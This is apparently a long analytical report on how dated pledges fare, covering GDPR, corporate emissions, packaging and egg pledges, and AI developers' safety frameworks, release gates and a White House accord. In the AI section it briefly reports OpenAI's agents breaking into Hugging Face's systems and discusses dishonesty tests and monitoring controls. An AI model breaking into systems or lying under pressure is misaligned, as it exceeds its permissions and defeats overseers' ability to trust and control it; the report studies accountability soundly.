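Outsiders can't tell whether a company deleted a customer's records or only hid them from its staff. They rarely learn of a breach that a company failed to report. Risk assessments normally stay in the company's files, so outsiders usually can't tell whether one was done carefully or copied from last year's.

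Counts can also mislead because the law changes what gets counted. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites a finding that recorded page views and online sales on a set of websites fell by 12% after GDPR. According to Lefrere and colleagues, the same research put the real fall in page views at as little as 0.4%. Visitors who refuse tracking presumably still read the pages but aren't counted. Similarly, a rise in breach reports may mean that companies are losing more data or that they are reporting losses more honestly.

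It is therefore unclear how far the website results apply to the rest of GDPR. Compliance with hidden duties may have declined more than compliance with visible ones. The model of the builder and the homeowner predicts this, because a company gains little from careful work that nobody can see. But websites that sell advertising have an unusually strong financial reason to resume tracking. A hospital or a town council earns nothing by keeping old records, so it may have complied better than a news site.

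Regulators are better placed than researchers to find out, because they can demand a company's records of requests, breaches and risk assessments. But that takes people and money, and in a 2020 survey cited by Johnson and colleagues, 21 of 30 national data protection authorities said they lacked enough staff, funding or technical resources.

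## Corporate pledges whose date arrives unnoticed

A company that misses a voluntary target usually runs no risk of a fine, so the consequences depend on whether anyone notices. By contrast, a website that broke the GDPR after May 2018 ran at least some risk of a fine.

In 2017, the Finnish airline Finnair announced that by 2020 it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17% from the 2013 level. When 2020 came, its financial statements did not mention the target, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

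Finnair's target lapsed rather than failed, because the airline did not report falling short. A company may have met a target that lapsed, but outsiders can't easily tell. Other companies announce that they are dropping a target or moving its date. That also breaks the promise, but customers and investors know about it.

### What happened to the 2020 emissions targets

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (January 2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu traced the targets of 1,041 firms that had promised to reduce their emissions by 2020. Their data came from questionnaires that companies answer every year for CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project. They kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered over 80% of a firm's emissions, either from its own operations or from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

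They sorted the targets by what each firm had last reported:

- *Achieved*: the firm reported that it had reached the target, in 2020 or earlier.
- *Failed*: the firm was still reporting on the target in the 2021 questionnaire, which covered 2020, and had not reached it.
- *Disappeared*: the firm had stopped reporting on the target before the 2021 questionnaire, without having reached it.

The study classed a firm with several targets as "failed" if it failed any of them, but as "disappeared" only if it had neither met nor failed any other target. A firm that met one target and silently dropped another therefore counted as a success. The study also left out firms that had stopped answering CDP altogether. Both choices probably make lapses look rarer than they were.

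| Outcome | Firms | Firms that issued a press release on the outcome | Firms whose outcome the media covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 (61%) | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 (9%) | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (31%) | 0 | 0 |

Even the firms that failed to meet their pledges seldom drew attention to it. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of these 88 firms. Only 26 acknowledged the miss, and 16 of those used plain words such as "failed" or "missed".

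Firms also did not seem to be penalised for missing their targets. Share prices and trading volumes did not react significantly when CDP released the results, when firms published their reports or when news articles appeared. Compared with firms that had met their targets, those that missed them did not suffer significantly worse media sentiment or environmental ratings, and their shareholders did not put forward more environmental proposals. The researchers checked whether investors had already reacted to earlier progress reports, or had forgiven firms because of COVID-19 or because the targets were ambitious, but these explanations did not account for the result. One ratings agency, MSCI, did give lower scores to firms that had missed unambitious targets.

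Firms would have met some of the 320 disappeared targets. Where a firm had promised a cut in total emissions, the researchers could compare the target with the emissions it later disclosed, and 63.2% of these firms would have missed. Some firms seem to have replaced the old target with a more ambitious one for a later year. But firms whose targets disappeared had also been behind schedule more often than the successful firms, which suggests that others gave up on a target they expected to miss. The pandemic can't explain most of the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020.

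The energy sector shows why it matters to count lapses separately from failures. About 39% of its firms had targets that disappeared, the highest share of any sector. Only two of its firms failed their targets, so a list of failures alone would make the sector look reliable.

### Why the reward comes first

Firms gained more from making these promises than from keeping them. The media covered 89 firms when they announced their 2020 targets, but only 51 once the results were known. After a firm announced a target, media sentiment towards it improved, as did its environmental scores from two ratings providers. NewClimate Institute, citing the 2020 study, argues that the present system "rewards ambition over action".

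Companies are rewarded when they announce a target because the announcement is easier to report than the outcome. A company chooses when to announce and can give journalists the story in a press release. A ratings agency can immediately give it credit for having a target. To report the outcome, someone has to remember the promise years later, find the final figure and compare the two. Investors got CDP's data for 2020 on 11 October 2021, more than nine months after the target year ended. The managers who made the promise may have left by then, much like the technology chiefs who expected to be gone before 2000.

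Admitting failure can also bring bad publicity. FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear made the news after admitting in their own reports that they had missed their targets. They were among 16 firms that plainly admitted failure. None of the other 72 firms that failed made the news, nor did any of the 320 whose targets disappeared. From the day before the article to ten days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8% worse than expected given the wider market, and FedEx's did 4.2% worse. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases can't establish that the articles caused any of this, but a manager who noticed that only firms admitting failure made the news would have good reason to say nothing.

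Shareholders do not seem to reward announcements. In the 2020 study, share prices did not react significantly to them, though that test covered only 90 firms. Jiang, Kim and Lu later examined 2,417 announcements in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (2025) and found that share prices tended to fall. They suggest that some firms announce targets anyway because managers' pay depends partly on environmental and social goals, and that others expect to benefit once climate regulation arrives.

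### Why 633 successes prove little

Three-fifths of the firms reported meeting their 2020 emissions targets, but they chose their own targets and reported their own progress, so this doesn't show that the deadline made them cut emissions. A firm that already planned to close an old power plant in 2018, for example, could safely promise a cut by 2020.

A firm can also announce a target when most of the work is done. Suppose a firm emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2010 and 82,000 tonnes in 2016, and then promised in 2016 to cut emissions by 20% from the 2010 level by 2020. It would already have made 18,000 of the 20,000 tonnes of cuts. The 2020 study would treat this as a ten-year target because it measured length from the base year. Finnair announced its target for 2013 to 2020 after four of the seven years had passed.

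A factory that closed for part of 2020 because of the pandemic emitted less without any effort, which made a target for total emissions easier to meet. Targets for emissions per unit of output could become harder to meet, since a half-empty plane burns nearly as much fuel as a full one. Jiang and colleagues partly dealt with this by looking separately at reductions from deliberate measures such as energy efficiency and renewable power. Failed firms had made smaller deliberate reductions than successful ones, so the categories reflect real differences in effort. The comparison doesn't establish what the successful firms would have done without a target, and firms with 2020 targets already had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP.

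Some of the reported successes may not be real. Firms in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or a carbon price had lower success rates, mainly because more of their targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under pressure may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it, or that firms elsewhere may be claiming successes that a regulator would have questioned.

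Harder targets were no more likely to fail than easy ones. This counts against the excuse that firms missed because they aimed too high, but it doesn't show that a harder target produces larger cuts, because firms that know how to reduce emissions may be more willing to set one. The later paper offers indirect evidence, since firms whose shares fell more after the announcement went on to cut their emissions more. Investors may recognise a target that will cost the firm money, and firms may be more likely to act on a target they have seriously planned for.

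### Plastic packaging

In 2018 the Ellen MacArthur Foundation, a British charity, launched the Global Commitment with the UN Environment Programme. Companies that signed it handle about 20% of the world's plastic packaging. By 2025 they were to make all their plastic packaging reusable, recyclable or compostable, get rid of unnecessary packaging and use more recycled plastic (Packaging Dive, 2025).

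The Ellen MacArthur Foundation published results every year for each company in its Global Commitment. According to its *Global Commitment 2022 Progress Report* (2022), signatories also had to set a 2025 target for reducing either their total plastic packaging or their virgin plastic (plastic with no recycled content) to remain in the scheme.

These reports made the shortfall public early, although they did not get the companies to their goals. In 2022, Recycling Today reported the foundation's warning that most organisations would "almost certainly" miss the target of 100% reusable, recyclable or compostable packaging. Two years later, signatories were still short of their targets.

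The foundation released the final figures on 1 December 2026. By 2025, brands and retailers in the scheme were using 13% less virgin plastic than in 2018 and had quadrupled the share of recycled content in their packaging, according to WebWire's *One year in, the 2030 Plastics Agenda is in motion*. The market as a whole increased its use of virgin plastic by 16%. Some companies did much better than average, including the household products maker SC Johnson, which had cut its virgin plastic by 33% by 2024.

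The comparison with the wider market is encouraging, but companies that volunteered were probably keener on recycling to begin with. It's also unclear what happened in the last year. *Pioneers of circular plastic packaging push for new policies* (Ingredients Network, December 2025) put the reduction in virgin plastic at 6%. If the two figures cover the same companies, more than half of the seven-year reduction appeared in the final year's data. That could reflect a rush before the deadline or a change in which companies the foundation counted.

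The next phase runs to 2030 and is looser. Reducing virgin plastic is now the main goal, but companies set targets to suit their own products and report on them individually (Rachal, 2026, *EMF evolves its approach to collective plastic reduction*). SC Johnson, for example, now aims for a 55% reduction. A company is more likely to meet a target designed around its own business, but outsiders will find it harder to compare companies.

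### Cage-free eggs

Over the past decade, more than 2,700 companies have pledged to stop buying eggs from caged hens. More than 1,000 of these pledges, about 40%, were due in 2025. Campaign groups had negotiated many of them and kept lists of which companies had fulfilled their pledges.

Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* reports that by February 2026 companies had fulfilled 64% of the pledges due in 2025 or earlier, compared with 93% of those with a 2024 deadline. The gap is partly because companies sometimes finish late, and those with later deadlines have had less time to do so. The Humane League, a campaign group, reported that fulfilment of the older pledges had risen from 89% to 92% in the year to July 2025. These percentages are also based on the number of companies rather than the number of hens. When Betts posted the 92% figure online, a reader pointed out that it would overstate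 progress if the companies that had finished were smaller than the rest.

Companies that missed the 2025 date handled it in different ways. Open Philanthropy's *Despite setbacks, battery cages are on the retreat* (2025) recorded their positions seven months before the deadline:

- Walmart and Kroger had openly backed away from their pledges, and the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize had postponed its date by seven years.
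- Albertsons and Marriott still published progress figures but had quietly removed the promise to reach 100%.
- Subway and Best Western still said they would finish on time but had not published progress for years.

Subway and Best Western were closest to a lapse, although campaigners were pressing both of them and had noticed the silence.

Lack of time is a poor excuse for most of these companies. Leading US restaurants and convenience stores that kept their pledges took 6.57 years on average, and Target, which pledged in 2016, had given itself nine. The average leaves out companies that never finished, so it understates the time needed across all companies, but a longer deadline did not guarantee success. Faunalytics notes that many companies chose dates because campaigners pressed for them or other companies were using them, without working out how long the change would take. Some had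 already postponed once, including Marriott, which had an earlier pledge due in 2015, according to Open Philanthropy.

### The same pledge in different places

Several multinationals promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025. Comparing each company's results by region is a useful test, because the promise and the date are the same everywhere. The regional figures come from a campaigners' press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), which quotes the companies' own reports.

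| Company and measure | North America or Europe | Asia |
|---|---|---|
| IHG: hotels in line with the pledge, 2025 | 99.2% (US) | 0% (Greater China) |
| Marriott: share of egg spending at hotels it manages, 2025 | 90.84% (US) | 59.13% (Greater China) |
| Unilever: share of eggs | 100% (Europe and North America) | 7% (Asia and Oceania, 2023) |

The date can't explain these differences. Supply partly explains them, since cage-free farming is less developed in much of Asia. But US and European companies also faced more campaigns, and some faced laws. By mid-2025, seven US states had banned the sale of eggs from caged hens.

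The laws seem to have mattered a good deal. Target blamed the price of cage-free eggs for missing its pledge. Open Philanthropy found that a Target store in Chicago charged at least $4.69 for a dozen cage-free eggs and $2.99 for a dozen from caged hens. In neighbouring Michigan, where the law allows only cage-free eggs, Target sold a dozen for $2.99. This is a single comparison, but other chains showed a similar pattern, and producers' costs differed by only 19 cents a dozen.

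Shoppers could in principle exert the same pressure, but only if they know a pledge exists. In one survey cited by Faunalytics, 46% of a US grocery chain's customers said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if it broke a cage-free promise. In another, 56% of people who bought eggs didn't know whether their grocery store had made such a promise.

Companies that buy eggs have more power over farmers than shoppers have over companies. Farmers rarely change their systems until large buyers require it. A study of 44 countries over 13 years linked each new corporate pledge to a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens kept cage-free, after allowing for legislation. This is a correlation, but it suggests the pledges had some effect even though many companies broke them. About 46% of US hens are now cage-free, up from 6% in 2015. One researcher had estimated that the share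 would need to reach 75% by 2025 for companies to keep their promises.

Most companies can apparently ignore public tracking when a pledge is expensive and they face less pressure over it. Chicken Watch, the source of the cage-free figures, also tracks the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of five standards for chickens raised for meat. By February 2026, companies had fulfilled only 6% of the pledges due in 2025 or earlier, and 76% had not publicly reported their progress. This campaign is newer than the cage-free one, and its standards require slower-growing breeds that cost more to raise.

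### What kept pledges from lapsing

Interim dates matter because companies usually abandon a target before its final date. About 85% of the emissions targets that disappeared were gone from the record before 2020, so a check in that year would have come too late. The yearly packaging reports gave at least three years' warning of the main shortfall but did not close it. No study here compares similar pledges with and without interim dates.

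A named tracker has to look for what is missing as well as collect what companies send. CDP had the data on all 1,041 firms, but no newspaper reported that any target had disappeared until researchers compared one year's answers with the next. Lu and colleagues recommend in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* that monitoring bodies pay particular attention to targets that vanish. The Humane League does a similar check on egg pledges. In *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026), it praised Campbell's, PepsiCo and Hershey's for reaching 100% and asked which of the others had "simply gone quiet".

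Targets disappeared more often in countries with a general duty to disclose environmental data, so that duty did not prevent lapses. A narrower duty to report the outcome of every announced target, even one that has since been replaced, might work better. Lu and colleagues also suggest announcing the results on fixed days, as companies do with their profits, so that journalists and investors know when to look.

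Such a duty would achieve little while companies suffer less for staying silent than for admitting failure. The packaging scheme had this problem too. The Ellen MacArthur Foundation complained that companies which published their progress "faced the closest scrutiny", while the 80% of the market outside the scheme stayed largely out of view. One remedy is to assume the worst about a missing figure. When Open Philanthropy compared leading supermarkets, it counted any retailer that published no figure as selling no cage-free eggs. A retailer whose real figure is 30% then does better by publishing it.

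## Dated safety commitments by AI developers

Sixteen companies made the AI industry's first dated safety promise at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, agreeing to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The list of signatories, in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), later grew to twenty. The promise had public trackers, whereas many corporate emissions targets for 2020 disappeared because nobody was checking them company by company.

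Only the framework the companies promised had a date. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they also undertook to assess risks throughout a model's life, to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model. Assessing risks is a continuing duty, and the promise to hold back a dangerous model depends on what the model can do.

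### Seven frameworks in fifteen days

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one. The first versions appeared on these dates:

| Period | Developers and dates |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (19 September 2023), OpenAI (18 December 2023), Google DeepMind (17 May 2024) |
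| Summer 2024 | Naver (17 June), Magic (2 July) |
| February 2025 | Meta (3rd), G42 (6th), Microsoft (8th), Amazon (9th), xAI (10th, a draft), Cohere (11th), Nvidia (17th) |

No company published a first safety framework in the seven months between Magic's and Meta's, and then seven appeared in fifteen days. Thirteen of the original sixteen signatories had no framework when they signed. By the end of the Paris summit, seven of those thirteen had one, counting xAI's draft, and six of them had published it in the nine days up to the summit's close.

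This cluster is hard to explain without the summit. But like the peak in drug approvals, it is a count of finished items and doesn't measure hours worked. A company could have written its framework in the autumn and held it back until the summit for the publicity.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the signatories that had not fulfilled their commitment. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published a framework.

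The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies on safety, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in July 2026, and it urged Mistral to publish one. The commitments did not lapse completely, because the trackers let anyone look up which companies had missed them, but this did not get the frameworks written.

### What the documents contained

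The frameworks that developers did publish scored poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded all twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

No company scored 25% or more for defining how much risk it would accept. Most scored close to zero for committing to look for dangers not already on their lists. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development.

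These are demanding criteria for a young industry, but a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. A lack of known methods therefore does not fully explain the low scores. However, the study assessed what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it commits to in its framework.

Anthropic published its first framework without a deadline and had revised it several times before the assessment. Cohere published its framework on the second day of the Paris summit. Comparing these two companies can't show whether rushing to meet a deadline produces thin documents, because Anthropic also builds more capable models and has more reason to spend staff time on severe risks.

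An earlier set of promises suggests that companies give more attention to visible work even without a deadline. In 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, with no common deadline. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%. For protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Because the scores measure disclosure, some of these companies may protect their weights well but say little about it.

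The Seoul deadline therefore produced documents, but there is little evidence about how much testing or security work came with them. The documents were still useful. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, notes that lawmakers in California and New York built on them by requiring large developers to publish and follow frameworks. A written threshold also lets outsiders notice when a company crosses it, as happened at xAI.

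### xAI's four dates

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the Seoul date with a draft that, according to Gallagher, consisted largely of placeholders. The company gave itself until 10 May 2025 to publish a finished version and missed that date by 102 days. Gallagher, who works with the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies, calls the framework six months late because she counts from the Seoul deadline.

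Zhu compared each version with the previous one and counted *material changes*, those that alter what the company has committed to do. In the table, "Weaker" includes commitments that xAI removed.

| Date | Event | Material changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | Draft published | – |
| 20 February 2025 | Draft revised | 1 weaker |
| 10 May 2025 | Own deadline missed | – |
| 20 August 2025 | Full framework | 17 weaker, 10 stronger, 7 new |
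| 30 December 2025 | New version | 1 weaker, 3 stronger, 5 new |
| 30 June 2026 | Revised version | 24 weaker, 10 stronger, 10 new |

The August framework set an unusually clear rule that xAI would deploy a model only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. This is a *release gate*, which bars a company from deploying a model until the company has completed stated safety work or, as here, the model has passed a stated test.

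A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher responds that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when the model acts on its own, as coding models often do. xAI's later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had a rate of 49%, just within the limit.

California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026, and the next version of xAI's safety framework is dated two days earlier. The legal deadline appears to have prompted the update after the voluntary one had failed to. xAI had good reason to treat the two deadlines differently, since California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation.

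But xAI had more to do in May, when it had to turn placeholders into a framework, than in December, when it made only nine material changes to an existing one. The August version also may not have been purely voluntary, because the EU's duties for makers of general-purpose AI models had begun to apply 18 days earlier, on 2 August. xAI's record is therefore only weak evidence that companies take legal dates more seriously.

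The legal date also did little to protect the content. In June 2026, xAI replaced the numerical limit on dishonesty with a general promise to judge whether each risk was acceptable. California requires developers to publish a justification for material changes, but Zhu found no published account of this or any earlier xAI revision.

### Europe moves its dates

A legal deadline can also move, as it did for the "high-risk" rules in the EU's AI Act. These rules cover AI used for decisions in areas such as hiring, credit and education, and AI built into products such as medical devices. They matter more to the companies that build those systems than to frontier developers, whose general-purpose models come under a separate part of the Act.

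The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start for the first group and 2 August 2027 for products. By then, companies were supposed to have technical standards that explained in detail how to comply, but the standards were late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the rules instead begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or twelve months after for products. They would begin no later than 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for products.

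The law adopted in June 2026 dropped the condition and kept the two backstops as fixed dates.

Suppose the standards for hiring software are ready on 1 December 2026. Under the Commission's proposal, the rules would begin on 1 June 2027. Under the adopted law, they begin six months later, on 2 December 2027. If the standards are not ready until 2028, the rules begin on 2 December 2027 under both versions, and companies have to comply before the standards are ready. Fixing the dates could therefore delay the rules compared with the proposal, but could not bring them forward.

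The case for the condition is that a company can't sensibly build to a standard that nobody has written. Companies preparing for Section 404 had the same problem. A condition also prevents a deadline from taking effect before companies have the tools to meet it.

Fixed dates are easier to plan around than conditions. A company can hire staff and sign contracts for December 2027, but not for "six months after an announcement". A condition also gives some companies a reason to go slowly, because companies help write the technical standards, and those that would rather not face the rules would gain from every month the standards were late. The people doing the work also have no firm date to start by, which research on procrastination suggests makes delay more likely. The backstops would have limited these delays by bringing back a fixed date.

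Neither approach helps a company that had prepared for August 2026. Until the new law passed in June, a careful company had to keep preparing for a date about two months away. Competitors that had gambled on a postponement saved the cost of preparing. Small US companies had the same experience when Congress exempted them from an audit that some had already paid to prepare for.

Some of the early work, such as a list of every AI system a company uses or a procedure for recording failures, is useful whatever the deadline. Work done to match a draft standard is more likely to be wasted, since the final version may differ. The more lasting harm may be to future preparation, because a company that saw others lose out in 2026 after preparing early has less reason to prepare early for 2027.

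### When the launch date comes first

Most of the dates that matter inside an AI company are product launch dates. Safety testing comes near the end of development, so if the model is late and the launch date doesn't move, testers have less time.

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests of its model GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners on safety.

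In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, where they once had months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. This answer is reasonable for test questions, since a computer can run thousands of them overnight, but less convincing for work in which a person has to find a new way to misuse a model, study the result and try again.

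In September 2026 the New York Times described company emails in which OpenAI executives called for faster model testing. According to Duball's summary of the story in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity and did not carry out appropriate security checks. This happened months before OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The sequence is troubling, but it does not establish that slower testing would have prevented the break-in.

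Gallagher describes two other cases from February 2026 in which companies released models while outsiders disputed whether the companies had done the safety work their frameworks required.

Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode on 12 February. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson first said that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, Google made the model available to the public a week before publishing its safety documentation.

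OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Critics said OpenAI's framework required models with this rating to have safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability.

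In both disputes, the company that wanted to launch also decided whether it had met its own conditions for release. Neither dispute clearly shows that a launch date affected safety work. Google may have done all the necessary testing and been slow to publish the results, and OpenAI might have interpreted its rule the same way even with another six months before launch.

The evidence on launch dates is much thinner than the evidence on drug reviews. Carpenter and colleagues examined more than a thousand approvals to see what happened when the deadline moved. Outsiders studying AI models have only a handful of leaks and the companies' replies. Nobody publishes the number of days between the first working version of a model and its release, or how many of those days went on safety tests. These figures would at least show whether launches displace safety work regularly or only in the cases that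 staff complained about, although shorter testing is not necessarily worse.

### Commitments that weakened

By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels, which the reviewers called moving the goalposts. They also observed that five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe drew near, but that some of these still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

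Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. It received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and Mistral.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. These are fair reasons to be cautious about the grades. The claim about pause promises is easier to check because the old and new texts are public.

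Zhu's comparison of those texts supports the same conclusion. Across twelve revisions by seven companies, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The share falls to just under half if new commitments are included. An AI model did much of the sorting and no second person checked it independently, but the main result held up when other AI models repeated part of the work.

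Some of the commitments that weakened were themselves about timing:

- Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve, explaining that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations".
- Naver, a South Korean company, had aimed to evaluate its AI systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. Its July 2026 version replaced this with checks tied to how a system is used.

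Microsoft's change is a small example of a legal minimum becoming a company's normal practice. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a minimum of one review every twelve months, and Microsoft, which had been doing twice as many, cut back to that level. Naver's change is harder to judge, because checks before and after each launch may catch more than a quarterly review of a system that has hardly changed.

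The promises to pause had no date, so decay after a deadline cannot explain why they weakened. They depended on a *capability trigger*, a condition that makes a duty fall due when a model can do a specified thing. They weakened as the models came closer to the trigger.

Competition is a more likely cause. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets it consider competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy. In February 2026, Anthropic also pointed to competitors when it dropped its promise to pause.

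California's law made no obvious difference. In revisions before 2026, 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% in later revisions. With so few companies in each group, that drop could easily be due to chance.

### The White House accord gets its dates

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It called for internal controls on models, outside audits and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. It had no dates or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding".

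The wording was weak even for a voluntary agreement. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, examined it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, so a company that doesn't adopt them hasn't broken the agreement. They use "will" only when agreeing to meet regularly to set standards. Martin also argued that the accord left companies with the same commercial reasons to invest in more capable models instead of safety.

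Others were more hopeful. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" and saw a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters it was a start.

The dates came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them, with SpaceX in place of xAI:

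| Due by | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with a timetable, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord |

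The companies therefore had four weeks for the first three items and just over eight for the rest. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to monitor models' alignment in "critical areas" and keep the models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

Dated commitments are an improvement on statements of what companies should do. From 1 January, anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will find that hard to hide. The date may matter most for companies that have done the least. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so forming one would be a real change there, whereas a company that already has such a team might meet the same commitment with just an announcement.

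A company can finish every item on the list in a day or a few weeks, such as signing a contract or holding a meeting. Monitoring and keeping the controls in working order, by contrast, are continuing duties. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for completing their work.

The order of the dates is also a little odd. Companies are to hire auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for the controls. This may be sensible, since an auditor who arrives early can point out gaps while the standards are still in draft. But board committees are to review compliance by the day the standards are due, which leaves them little or no experience of the controls to review.

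The companies will also write those standards themselves. Gallagher had warned earlier in the year that audits achieve little if the rules behind them lack substance. In financial auditing, by contrast, an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. An AI auditor may correctly find that a company has met its own minimum standards even if those standards are too low.

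## How one AI company's safety targets moved its effort

Outsiders can see when an AI company publishes a safety framework, but they rarely learn what its staff stopped doing to meet a target. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a partial exception. It publishes each version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with notes on the changes, and one of the people who rewrote the policy has described how the old one affected work there. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic and its staff, who have an interest in how the company looks, and it includes no records of how people spent their time.

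### Three days late

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, required Anthropic to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported that it had finished the latest round three days late. It said the delay had given its teams time to improve their *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. Elicitation matters because a model tested with poor instructions may do badly and look safer than it is.

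Some of the tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and counting the best one. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have hidden much of the model's ability.

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six in the second version of its policy, to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Companies rarely say this directly that a recurring deadline was making their safety work worse. But a company that wanted to test less often could give the same reason, and Anthropic could also have avoided the rush by keeping the three-month interval and starting each round earlier.

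Whether the longer interval is safer depends on how much worse the rushed tests were. Suppose a model gains a dangerous ability at a random moment between two rounds of testing. The next round comes six weeks later on average with quarterly tests, and three months later with six-monthly tests. If careful six-monthly tests catch the ability nine times in ten, and a miss means waiting for the next round, the average delay before anyone notices is about 3.7 months. Rushed quarterly tests would have a longer average delay only if they missed the ability more than about four times in ten.

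This calculation gives each round an independent chance of success. But testers who leave out the same technique every quarter could keep missing the same ability, which strengthens the case for fewer and better tests. Anthropic's review included no error rates, so outsiders can't tell which side of the threshold it was on.

### What the ASL-3 target got done

The policy's main requirements depended on a model's abilities rather than on dates. Anthropic (2026) describes them as "if-then" commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if those abilities passed a certain level. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The ASL-3 deployment standard was mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and the ASL-3 security standard was meant to prevent the theft of model weights. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for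 the relevant models in May 2025.

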